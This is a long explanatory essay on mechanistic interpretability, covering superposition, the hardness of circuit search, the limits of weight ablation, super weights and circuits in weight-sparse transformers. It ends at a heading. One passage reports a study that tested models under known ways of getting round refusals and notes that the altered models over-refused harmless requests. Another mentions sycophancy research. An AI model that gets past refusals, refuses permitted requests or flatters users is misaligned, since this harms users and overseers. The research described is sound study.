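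They also warned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and later work has changed the account in several ways. In the original account, interference is noise that a network has to filter out. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in each of many Wikipedia passages, and trained networks to compress these lists. Words that often occur together got overlapping directions, so "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". The months formed a circle, as other researchers had found in language models. This helpful overlap was most common when the compression was severe or training penalised large weights. Some overlaps in a real model may therefore record which things go together, and removing them as noise would lose that information.

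A neuron that responds to several features isn't proof of superposition either. Shi and colleagues describe two features at right angles, each with its own neuron. If we rotate both directions by 45°, each neuron responds to both features, but the features still don't interfere. Some features are also easy to miss. If two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions, the best linear readout explains only half the variation in each, however rare they are. A readout with ReLU recovers almost all of it when they are rare. A researcher who tests only linear readouts could conclude that a feature is barely represented, even though the next layer can recover it almost perfectly.

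Superposition also seems to help less with computing than with storing. According to Shi and colleagues, Adler and Shavit proved in 2024 that, for one family of yes-or-no tasks, the number of results a network can compute grows no faster than roughly the square of its width. The number it can store, by contrast, grows exponentially. Nobody has a list of a trained language model's true features, so researchers have to estimate the features' directions before they can measure how much they overlap.

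### Parts that matter only together

Removing a model's parts one at a time to find the important ones can mislead. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a small example. A model has two inputs, *a* and *b*, each 0 or 1, and six parts, which compute *b*, *a*, *a*, *a* ⊕ *b*, *a* ⊕ *b* and 0. Here ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The model combines the results of all six parts with ⊕. The two *a*s cancel, as do the two copies of *a* ⊕ *b*, so the output is always *b*.

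The first three parts alone also give the right answer, because *b* ⊕ *a* ⊕ *a* = *b*. All three look necessary, since removing any one of them makes the output wrong on some inputs, but the circuit still works if we remove both *a*s, because the remaining part gives *b*. Parts two and four also work as a pair, since *a* ⊕ (*a* ⊕ *b*) = *b*, though neither works alone. The model therefore has two circuits that can't be reduced further and have no parts in common.

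To be sure of finding the smallest circuit, a brute-force search might have to test every subset of the parts. A set of *n* parts has 2^*n* subsets, which is 64 for this example and 65,536 for the 16 neurons in ARC's network. The four-layer transformer has 12,288 MLP neurons, which have about 10^3,699 subsets. Testing its neurons one at a time takes 12,288 tests, and testing every pair takes about 75 million, but neither reveals an effect that needs three neurons.

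A better search method might avoid most of these tests. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) investigated how much any method could reduce the searching in MLPs. They counted a set of neurons as a circuit if it gives the full model's output when all the other neurons are set to zero. They proved that deciding whether a circuit of at most a given size exists is NP-complete, even for a single input. One can therefore check a proposed circuit quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every large network, and most computer scientists think no such method exists.

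Finding the smallest circuit that matches a model's behaviour is hard even when the network is shallow. Under standard assumptions, no fast method can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest size. The problem is harder still if the circuit has to match the model on every possible input, because even checking a proposed circuit can mean searching through all the inputs.

A weaker but feasible goal is to find what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, one that works and contains at least one neuron whose removal breaks it. If we remove a network's neurons one by one, in any order, some removal must break a working circuit, because the full network works and the empty one doesn't. Binary search finds such a removal in about 14 tests for 12,288 neurons. But the circuit may still contain thousands of neurons that do nothing useful. Adolfi and colleagues argue that a popular method,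 which removes parts one at a time if the output hardly changes, is suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, and that this helps explain why its results are often larger than necessary or fail on new inputs.

### What a worst-case proof leaves open

These proofs show that some networks are hard to search, but not that trained networks are among them. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a parallel. In 1992 Blum and Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with two hidden units and one output unit can fit a given set of examples. People still train networks with billions of parameters, because they don't need a method that works on every set of examples.

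Circuit finding might turn out the same way. Adolfi and colleagues point out that the single-input problems can be translated into a standard logic problem that existing programs often handle well, despite its worst-case difficulty. They accept that trained networks might have some structure that makes the search easier, but think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, since current methods often disagree with each other or find circuits that don't match the model. That evidence is about particular methods, so it's weaker than a proof that trained networks themselves are hard to search.

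The parallel with training is also limited, because we can tell that training has worked by testing the model on new data, but when someone finds a circuit of 200 neurons, we have no similarly easy way to tell whether a circuit of 20 would have been enough. Hadad and colleagues have used formal verification programs to prove that some circuits match their models over continuous ranges of inputs, but their experiments used standard vision networks, not language models.

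The proofs also concern a circuit's size, but a larger circuit with a regular structure can be easier to understand than a smaller one. If researchers stop requiring the smallest circuit, the proofs about finding it no longer apply, though researchers still need a way to find combined effects.

### How long would a full account be?

Morris and colleagues had transformers memorise random tokens and measured a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, 67 million parameters could hold about 241 million bits. This is about 10,000 pages of plain text, or 33 books of 300 pages, assuming 3,000 characters per page and eight bits per character. A good compression program can store English in about two bits per character, which would raise the total to 40,000 pages. A model with 100 billion parameters could hold about 15 million uncompressed pages.

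These figures estimate the most a trained model could store, not how much any particular model has stored. The 67-million-parameter transformer had the same capacity before training, when its weights were random and it had stored nothing. On ordinary text, Morris and colleagues' models memorised less about their training passages once the collection exceeded the models' capacity. A model can also give a correct answer it hasn't stored. If it gives the value of 2^100, for example, it may have memorised the number or worked it out.

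The ceiling isn't exact, partly because the models in the random-token experiments were all smaller than this one. The absolute limit for 67 million parameters of 16 bits each is about 1.07 billion bits. Choosing one order for the 3,072 neurons in a layer takes about 31,000 bits, so the freedom to reorder neurons in all four layers lowers this limit by only about 125,000 bits.

If a model held 241 million bits of unrelated facts, any explanation that predicted all its answers would have to be at least that long. Behaviour that follows a rule, such as addition, has no such minimum. Real models combine stored facts and rules in unknown proportions.

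A long account of a model can be easy to understand if we can read each part separately. A telephone directory is longer than most mathematical proofs but much easier to understand, because we can read one entry without reading the rest. Length becomes a serious obstacle when it comes with superposition, because the model's features then overlap and we can't read one without considering others.

### What if the model is modular?

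A model's size might not matter if the model consists of small modules that do separate jobs. A person can understand a car's fuel pump without thinking about the whole engine at once. Elhage and colleagues make a similar point about features, saying that a model has to be decomposable for people to reason about it without holding all of it in their heads.

Modularity would remove most of the problem of joint effects. If 12,000 neurons split into 1,200 independent groups of ten, each group has 1,024 subsets, so covering every subset in every group takes about 1.2 million tests instead of 2^12,000. If the groups interact through a few known connections, more tests are needed, but the number could still be manageable.

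Dividing the model into modules wouldn't shorten the full account of it, but people could read that account one module at a time. Neurons could still be rescaled and reordered inside each module, though a convention can deal with most of that freedom. Whether superposition remains depends on what the modules are made of. If each has its own neurons and weights, features in different modules can't share them, though features within a module still can. If the modules are groups of features, two modules may use the same neurons, and sorting the neurons into groups can't separate them. To benefit from modules, researchers would have to find them or train the model to have them, for example by forcing most of its weights to zero.

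### What if only one behaviour matters?

An explanation of one behaviour can leave out everything the model stores for other purposes. For example, an explanation of how a model closes brackets can omit its knowledge of capital cities. This removes most of the length problem, except when the behaviour itself requires recalling a large number of facts, such as the birthplaces of a million people.

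Studying only one narrow behaviour does not remove the problem of joint effects, because Adolfi and colleagues' result holds for a single input, the narrowest behaviour possible. Individual weights also remain ambiguous. Superposition causes less trouble if the chosen inputs activate few features, because interference requires at least two active features. But the weights that close brackets in code may also carry other features, so an explanation tested only on short pieces of code could fail on a page of French that activates those features.

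## What does removing some of the parameters reveal?

To explain a single behaviour, we can remove some of the parameters, usually by setting them to zero, and see whether the behaviour survives. This tests whether those parameters are necessary. To test whether they are sufficient, we have to keep them and remove all the others. The two tests can give different answers, just as a radio's power cable is necessary for playing music but not sufficient.

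The result of removing parameters holds only for the inputs we test. If we removed neurons 2 and 4 from ARC's 432-parameter network and tested it only on negative numbers, where both neurons stay at about zero, we would conclude that they do almost nothing.

### Two weights that cancel, and two that back each other up

Suppose a model should output the same positive number *x* that it receives. It passes *x* straight through, but it also has two weights, 3 and −3, that each multiply *x* and add the result to the output:

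output = *x* + 3*x* − 3*x*

Another model does the same job with weights *p* and *q*, both equal to 1. The weight *p* passes *x* on, and *q* supplies whatever is missing:

output = *px* + ReLU(*qx* − *px*)

With an input of 2, removing weights from the two models gives these outputs:

| Weights removed | Cancelling model (3 and −3) | Backup model (*p* and *q*) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| Only 3, or only *p* | −4 | 2 |
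| Only −3, or only *q* | 8 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 0 |

Removing either weight alone makes the cancelling model fail, so both weights look essential, even though the model works with both removed. In the backup model, either *p* or *q* is enough. The model still works without one of them, so testing them one at a time makes both look useless, but it fails when both are removed. Whether a weight is necessary therefore depends on what else is still in the model.

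Larger groups can also cancel or back each other up, so some researchers search for the combinations that do the most damage.

Removing more parameters can even reverse the result. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) describes a small trained network that looks up the value belonging to a key. One input format gives the key itself, and the other gives a scrambled key that the network must unscramble first. Removing part of the weights in one set of attention heads and MLPs made the network fail on one format and left the other almost intact. Adding more components to that set switched the failure to the other format. Only one of the training runs showed both failures, so this shows that such reversals can happen but not that they are common.

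Pesce, He and Caldarelli (2026) found in *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning* that accuracy typically stays nearly constant as one removes more and more weights, then drops sharply. Weights that back each other up would produce this pattern, but so would a large number of useless weights. Some of their networks still worked with 0.1% of the original number of weights. The remaining weights kept changing as others were removed, though, so this shows how few weights the task needs, not which ones the original network relied on.

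### One weight among seven billion

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that a language model can depend on a single weight for almost everything it does. They set one weight to zero in Llama-7B, which has about seven billion. For comparison, they kept that weight and removed 7,000 other very large weights, some of them larger.

| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Accuracy at predicting a passage's last word | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
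|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.1% | 73.5% | 5.67 |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 69.2% | 69.9% | 6.08 |
| One "super weight" removed | 35.1% | 0.5% | 1,211 |
| Super weight removed, its activation restored | 50.1% | 12.8% | 721 |

Perplexity is another way to express cross-entropy loss. A perplexity of 5.67 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 5.67 equally likely tokens.

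The last row comes from an experiment on how the weight works. It is in the second matrix of an early MLP, where it multiplies a number that is already large and so creates a huge activation. This activation persists through the rest of the model, because later layers only add to it, and it has the same size and position whatever the prompt. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but put the activation back, the model regained about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in some other way. (In their full results, two of the seven tests return to exactly their original scores, to two decimal places, even though perplexity stays above 700. If those entries are copying errors, the true recovery is smaller.)

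Without the super weight, the model gives too much probability to punctuation and very common words. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model gives "cold" a probability of 81.4%. The altered model's most likely next word is "the", at 9.0%. The weight is necessary for so many things that removing it tells us little about any one of them, so this change doesn't mean that the weight stores the fact that winters are cold.

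Most of the models Yu and colleagues examined have no more than three super weights, and the highest number they found was six. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) removed the listed weights from five models, and all five collapsed. In five other models, they removed the two largest weights they could find, and nothing measurable changed. They conclude that the effect isn't universal, but their evidence is weak because the five unaffected models may have super weights that a search by size misses. Yu's group had found super weights by looking for spikes in the activations, and had already shown that removing thousands of large weights does little harm.

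Mixture-of-experts models may be less fragile. In the company blog post *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) describes a small test that used activation spikes to find candidate super weights in several of these models. Removing these weights stopped only Qwen3-MoE from writing coherent text. Its three super weights were in experts that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* had already identified as critical.

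### A small set for one kind of answer

It would be more informative to find weights that are necessary for one behaviour but hardly used for others. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, report such a set for writing harmful answers, such as malware or hate speech. In three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, they removed weights that mattered for harmful answers but not for ordinary tasks. These made up between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the total, which would be 40,000 to 80,000 weights in the smallest model.

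Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and a refusal doesn't show whether a model could have complied. Orgad and colleagues therefore tested the models under eight known ways of getting round refusals, and scored the answers by how willing and how specific they were. Removing the chosen weights sharply lowered the scores in all three models. Removing weights chosen using only one category of harm also reduced harmful answers in the others, so the categories must share some of the weights they depend on. Neither removing a similar number of random weights nor removing the weights ranked just below the chosen ones had this effect.

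Scores on general tests held up well, with the largest drop in following instructions. The altered models refused too many requests, including harmless ones for financial advice. When the researchers prevented them from refusing, they often answered harmful requests with incoherent text, though they could still recognise a harmful request and explain what was wrong with it. The researchers could also impair either harmful writing or refusal and leave the other largely intact, so it is unlikely that harmful writing is simply more fragile than refusal.

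Further training on harmful examples largely restored the behaviour, so the removal can't have erased most of the knowledge behind it. Orgad and colleagues claim to have shown only that the chosen weights are necessary for the behaviour, not that they are sufficient. The model collapses if all the other weights are set to zero, because writing a harmful answer also requires grammar, vocabulary and everything else used in writing any answer.

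Other behaviours may not depend on such a compact set. When the researchers applied the same method to factual knowledge, they couldn't separate it from the model's other abilities. Even for harmful answers, the separation was much clearer in safety-trained models than in earlier versions of the same models. Across saved versions of OLMo-3-7B, harmful writing became separable from general ability, independently of refusal, only after developers had trained the model to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones. Safety training therefore probably helped concentrate the behaviour in fewer weights, although these versions had also received more training of other kinds.

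*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) applies a similar method to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and removes 1,000 weights at a time. Both studies score each weight separately, then remove all the chosen weights together. The scores don't account for weights that cancel each other out or compensate for each other, so smaller or entirely different sets may have the same effect.

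### When later layers make up for the loss

Backups also occur in real language models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 32-layer model with seven billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's output adds to the score of the model's top answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much that score falls when they replace the layer's output and let the later layers respond.

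For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. This is unexpected because later layers might also depend on what the layer produced, which would make the total effect at least as large. In one example, removing the output of attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to add more to the top answer's score than usual. Some late MLPs that normally reduce the top answer's score also reduced it by less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the loss, so removing a layer that adds 10 points to the score lowers the final score by only about 3. A small drop after removing a layer is therefore poor evidence that the layer does little in the intact model.

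It isn't clear why a model would learn this, since it never loses a layer in normal use. Earlier researchers had suggested dropout, which switches off random units during training, but the model McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without it. They tested only one model and one type of prompt, and they removed whole layers instead of individual weights.

More recently, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that neighbouring layers can partly cancel each other even when no parameters have been removed. They compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The average was about −0.2 in five of seven model families. If both vectors are equally long, the later layer undoes about 20% of what the earlier one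 added. For comparison, two random vectors of 4,096 numbers, the width of one of the models, would typically have a similarity within 0.016 of zero.

When Patrawala and colleagues made a layer's contribution stronger or weaker, the next layer changed the strength of its correction. Removing a layer therefore also removes some of the next layer's correction, so the output changes by less than the removed layer's own contribution. They didn't find this pattern in GPT-2 or in Microsoft's Phi models. However, in 2022, Wang and colleagues found backup attention heads in the smallest version of GPT-2 that take over when other heads are missing, so a model can have one kind of compensation without the other.

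### Where a fact is, and where to change it

If a model stores a fact in a particular layer, that layer seems the natural place to change the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 652 facts in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model.

Causal tracing is a method for locating a fact in a model. For example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. Researchers then restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measure how much of the probability returns. A large recovery suggests that those layers carry the information. ROME is a method for editing a fact. It changes one matrix in one MLP to make the model give a chosen false answer.

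The tracing results didn't predict where editing would work. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger trace there.

These figures exaggerate the case because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for the tracing results to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The results across all these combinations are better evidence because tracing had much more variation left to explain. The layer accounted for 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

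Many layers may be able to store a given fact, and some of them happen to do so. An edit to a different layer could then override the stored answer. If so, tracing can correctly locate the information without helping researchers choose where to intervene. The experiments covered short English prompts and two models with at most six billion parameters, so the result might not hold for larger models or other kinds of knowledge.

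Subramanian and colleagues found a related result when they trained OLMo-1B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, while letting only selected weights change. When they trained 4,096 weights that they had identified as super weights, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 26.3%, about the same as guessing. When they trained 4,096 random weights in the same type of matrix, it rose to 64.2%, though they ran this comparison only once. Yu's list has two super weights for OLMo-1B, so nearly all of the 4,096 must have been other weights, chosen mainly for their size. The experiment is better evidence against training only a model's largest weights than against training only its super weights.

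Orgad and colleagues, by contrast, found that locating the weights behind harmful answers did help to suppress those answers. The results may differ because the two studies examined different behaviours. Hase and colleagues studied individual facts, which Orgad and colleagues' method couldn't isolate either, while safety training seems to have made harmful writing unusually easy to isolate. Disabling a behaviour may also be easier than adding a new one.

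### What to put in the gap

The effect of ablating an activation depends on the value that replaces it. Suppose a neuron's output is always between 9 and 11, and the next step subtracts 10, so the result is normally between −1 and 1. If we set the neuron to zero, the result is −10, far outside the range the rest of the model normally receives. If we set it to its average of 10, the result is 0, which is within that range. Using zero tests whether the model depends on the neuron's output at all, while using the average tests whether it depends on the output varying from one input to the next.

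Replacing an activation with its average can have little effect even when the model needs that activation. For example, Llama-7B's super weight creates an activation that is the same for every prompt, so replacing it with its average should change almost nothing. But restoring that constant value after removing the super weight repaired a good part of the damage, which shows that the model needs it.

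McGrath and colleagues instead replaced a layer's output with its output on other prompts. These values are realistic, but they carry information from the other prompt. If that prompt is also about a baseball player, the replacement may still make "baseball" more likely, and the layer will look less important than it is. Results varied a lot between replacements, so the researchers averaged over 15 for each ablation. In the network that looked up keys, copying in activations from another input led to different conclusions about the same component than removing part of the weights did.

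### What to test on

Removing the same parameters can look mild or disastrous depending on the test. When Subramanian and colleagues removed two super weights from OLMo-7B, its perplexity rose from 9.6 to 42,024, but its accuracy on ARC-Easy fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. ARC-Easy requires only that the right answer score higher than the three wrong ones. If the right answer's probability drops from 0.4 to 0.0004 and the others drop from 0.2 to 0.0002, the model is still marked correct, though it would almost never generate that answer itself. In Wesel's test, Qwen3-MoE wrote nonsense without its super weights but still scored above chance on multiple-choice questions.

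Removing parameters damages some abilities sooner than others. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023), a study of six models and eight tasks, found that shrinking a model harms its recall of facts before its ability to learn from examples in the prompt. Someone who tested only learning from examples could wrongly conclude that the removed parameters didn't matter.

The choice of text also matters for single weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) found in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* that descriptions of what a weight does often failed on new text, especially in dense models.

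### What a study of a subset can establish

Removing a subset of the parameters can show that:

- the model in its current state needs the subset for a behaviour on the tested inputs, provided that removing similar random subsets doesn't do the same damage
- two behaviours depend on at least partly different weights, if one can impair either of them and largely spare the other
- the subset is sufficient, if the behaviour survives the removal of everything else without any retraining.

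It can't show that:

- a part does nothing, just because removing it alone has no effect
- the subset is the whole mechanism, or the only subset whose removal would stop the behaviour
- the model has lost the underlying knowledge, which a little further training might make usable again
- the same weights are the best place to make a change
- the behaviour will also fail, or the other abilities survive, on kinds of input that nobody has tested
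- the weights produce the behaviour in any particular way, since removal shows only that the model depends on them.

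## Is a model easier to explain when most of its parameters are zero?

Ordinary training doesn't force a language model to keep its behaviours in separate weights, which is one reason removing weights afterwards gives untidy results. Another approach is to train a model with nearly all its weights set to zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which a person can trace, and the model has less room for superposition.

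Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models at OpenAI on Python code with most of their parameters set to zero. The circuits that performed simple tasks in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. But sparse models need far more computation than dense ones, and later work suggests that a small circuit can misrepresent the model it came from.

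### Keeping only the largest weights

The models are transformers similar to GPT-2, usually with eight layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers. Training starts with all the weights available. After every step, the training program keeps the weights furthest from zero in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps falls steadily over the first half of training to a target of about 1 in 1,000 for the sparsest models. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again, because the program still calculates an adjustment for every weight at every step.

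The limit also covers the constant terms and the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back. The only exception is a table with a score for each possible pair of consecutive tokens. The vocabulary has 2,048 tokens, so this table has about 4.2 million entries. It is easy to understand because each entry makes one token more or less likely to follow another, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store these pairs. The researchers also limit activations, allowing about a quarter of them to be nonzero at each point in the computation.

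### Finding the smallest circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of Python. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to follow a variable's name with ".add" if the variable was defined as a set, or "+=" if it was defined as a string.

They describe a circuit as nodes connected by edges. A node is a neuron, a single channel in an attention head, or a point where a layer reads one number from a token's vector or writes one to it. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. For each task, a pruning algorithm learns which nodes to keep by trading off accuracy against the number of nodes. It fixes the remaining nodes at their average values over the training text. The target is a loss of 0.15, which is what a model would get by giving the right answer a probability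 of 86% every time.

At every target loss the researchers tried, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's, averaged over the tasks. When they did the reverse, removing the circuit and keeping everything else, the model did much worse. The circuits were therefore both sufficient and necessary, at least on these tasks and when the removed parts were replaced with averages.

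Counting edges somewhat favours sparse models. If ten nodes feed into ten others, a dense model has 100 edges between them, while a sparse model might have ten. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the comparison on children's stories but counted nodes instead. All three sparse models had smaller circuits on two of the three tasks. On the third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of them had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The advantage therefore doesn't come only from counting edges, but it varies with the task.

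### Total and nonzero parameters

A weight-sparse model has two very different parameter counts. The total count includes every position in its matrices, while the nonzero count includes only the positions that hold a nonzero weight. (A mixture of experts is different because nearly all its weights are nonzero.) The two counts are far apart in Drori's two-layer models. The totals in the table can be calculated from the other two columns.

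| Length of vectors | Share of weights that are nonzero | Nonzero parameters | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | All | 1.4 million | 1.4 million |
| 1,024 | 1 in 64 | 0.5 million | 32 million |
| 3,072 | 1 in 200 | 1.3 million | 260 million |
| 4,096 | 1 in 500 | 0.9 million | 450 million |

When Gao and colleagues kept the total number of parameters fixed and made fewer of them nonzero, circuits got smaller but the models predicted code less well. When they kept the number of nonzero parameters fixed and made the model wider, circuits still got smaller, and the models predicted code better.

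For the same number of nonzero weights, each neuron in a wider model has fewer connections. If a matrix with 10,000 nonzero weights connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 neurons, each neuron has ten connections on average. If it connects 2,000 inputs to 2,000 neurons, each has five. The wider matrix can also express more functions, because each weight has four times as many possible positions. Specifying a position then takes two more bits per weight, so the arrangement of the 10,000 weights can carry about 20,000 extra bits. A full description of the model would have to include this arrangement, which the nonzero count leaves out.

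Training on more text didn't have the same double benefit. It improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

### Closing a string

The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The vocabulary has one token for an opening bracket with a double quotation mark, as in `print("hello`, and another for an opening bracket with a single quotation mark. The model has to choose the matching token to close the string.

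First, two neurons in the first MLP respond to the opening token. One detects quotes and is positive for both single and double quotes. The other distinguishes the two, and is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones.

An attention head in layer 10 uses the detector to determine where it attends and the classifier to determine what it copies. At the end of the string, the head attends mainly to the opening token, because the detector is active there. It copies the classifier's value from that token to the current position, where +1 makes a double closing quote more likely and −1 makes a single one more likely.

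The head's query seems to be the same for every token. To check this, the researchers replaced it with a constant across all the training text. This raised the model's average loss by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero, so a constant is a good approximation but not exact.

The four main components (the two neurons, the channel that directs attention and the channel that carries the copied value) have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Someone could check all 41 by hand to see what else these components do. That is much harder in a dense model, where a single neuron in a layer this wide would have thousands of edges.

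### Counting brackets by taking an average

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a Python list with one square bracket or two. The right answer depends on whether the list is inside another list. The model first detects opening brackets. An attention head in layer 2 then gives nearly equal weight to every earlier token, so its output is roughly the share of those tokens that are opening brackets. A head in layer 4 tests whether this share is high enough, and if it is, the model writes two closing brackets.

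Using the share of tokens that are opening brackets, instead of their count, should cause mistakes. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A simple list with one opening bracket in ten tokens has a share of 0.1, and a nested list with two in ten has a share of 0.2, so the model gets both right. But a nested list with two opening brackets in 40 tokens has a share of 0.05, so the model should close it with one bracket. Adding unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a simple list should cause the opposite mistake, where the model closes the list with two brackets.

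Gao and colleagues tried both, and the full model, with no parts removed, failed as predicted. As lists grew longer, its errors closely followed the fall in the value of the channel that carries the average. This is some of the best evidence in the paper, because the explanation predicted mistakes on inputs that the researchers hadn't used to find the circuit. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that they take an average too, though a different mechanism could fail in the same way.

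The short description of this circuit leaves out parts that the researchers judged redundant. The six channels it includes have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and the 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons it omits have 1,217 more. The researchers rescaled two of the remaining values to make up for some of the missing parts. They checked that the missing parts mostly repeated or amplified signals already in the circuit, but they warn that careless rescaling could hide superposition.

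A third circuit tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, using two attention heads to pass the information along in two steps. Its seven channels have 100 edges in total. The researchers chose these three circuits because they looked simple, and each took about one researcher-day to interpret. The circuits for the other 17 tasks might be harder to explain.

### A small circuit can mislead

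Drori found that the same kind of pruning can produce a circuit for a task the model never learned. In the ordinary version of one task, the model completes "when leo ran to the beach," with "he", or with "she" if the name is female. Drori also tried a nonsense version, in which the correct answer was "is" after male names and "when" after female ones. Pruning still produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The ordinary version needed about 10 nodes, so the nonsense version was only slightly harder.

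Pruning can produce a model that does the task differently from the full model, because choosing which of thousands of nodes to delete is itself a search for a combination that gives the right answers. In one pruned pronoun circuit, the attention head spread its attention evenly over the prompt, although in the full model it focused on the name. This still worked because all the information the head copied came from nodes that respond almost only to names. Elsewhere, a node that was positive for male names in the full model became negative for female names after pruning.

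Such circuits can also fail on slightly different inputs. In another task, the model completes sentences like "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her", where the pronoun refers to the first person named. Drori pruned the model using only sentences with one man and one woman. In those sentences, a circuit can find the right pronoun by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of the resulting circuits had learned only the second rule. They gave the right pronoun almost no probability when both people had the same gender, while the full model got 81% of such sentences right.

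Part of the problem may be the normalisation step, which rescales the model's vectors. When most nodes are removed, the vectors are smaller and this step scales them up more, so a few remaining nodes can have an outsized effect. When Drori fixed the scaling at the full model's values, the circuits needed many more nodes. These circuits handled same-gender sentences better in one model but worse in another.

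Drori's results don't show that the Python circuits are wrong, because Drori replaced deleted nodes with zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Drori chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful, though they would have added about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. A commenter on the post suggested a stricter test, in which an opponent chooses discarded nodes to switch back on to try to make the circuit fail. A circuit that relied on a lucky combination of deletions would probably fail this test.

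These results count against the pruning method more than against sparse training. Gao and colleagues also concede that their circuits don't pass the strictest tests of faithfulness. The bracket-counting explanation is better supported than most, because they tested its predictions on the unpruned model.

### What is one weight for?

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim look for the inputs, across all the text, on which a single weight matters, without choosing a task first. They set the weight to zero and see which of the model's predictions change most. They give the passages where those predictions occur to another language model, which writes up to 100 candidate descriptions as short Python functions, such as "the current token is import or from". Each function returns true or false at every position in the text.

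To score a description, they remove the weight everywhere except where the description says yes, and then do the opposite. If *L* is the average loss, the two scores are:

recovery = (*L* without the weight − *L* with it only where the description says yes) / (*L* without the weight − original *L*)

inverse = (*L* without the weight − *L* with it only where the description says no) / (*L* without the weight − original *L*)

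A good description has a recovery near 100% and an inverse near 0%. For example, removing one weight from Gao's Python model raises the loss by 0.00042, say from 2.34 to 2.34042. Restoring the weight only at "import" and "from" returns the loss to 2.34, so recovery is 100%. Restoring it everywhere else leaves the loss at 2.34042, so the inverse is 0%.

In one of Drori's models, the description of one weight misses most of that weight's effect on the loss. According to the description, the weight matters at "would" and "could", but restoring it there recovers only 27% of the loss, while restoring it everywhere else recovers 73%.

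The overall score is the lower of recovery and one minus the inverse, and a weight passes if this score is at least 0.75. A description may apply to at most half of all positions, since one that applied to every position would have perfect recovery. A description that applied to a random half of positions would score about 0.5.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested samples of MLP weights from four models. A weight counts toward the robust rate only if its average score over ten new samples of text is above the threshold and reliably higher than an uninterpretable weight's.

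| Model | Pass on the original text | Pass on one new sample | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao's sparse Python model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

According to the abstract, 12 to 31% of the weights in a sparse model have a single short description. This range doesn't match any column of the table, and the paper doesn't explain where it comes from. Each end falls between the corresponding rate for one new sample (17.2% and 35.3%) and the robust rate (9.6% and 15.0%), so the researchers may have used a test of intermediate strictness or results from another version. The robust rates are safer to quote because the paper defines them clearly and they depend least on the choice of text.

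The difference between sparse and dense models is more reliable than any of the individual rates. Changing the language model that wrote the descriptions shifted the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the four models stayed in the same order. Drori's two models are the fairest to compare because they share the same training text and general design. Even between those two, part of the gap arises because a single weight in a dense model rarely has much effect, which makes descriptions of it hard to confirm. The low rates for dense models therefore show that single weights are a poor unit for explaining them, and other units might work better.

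### What the descriptions leave out

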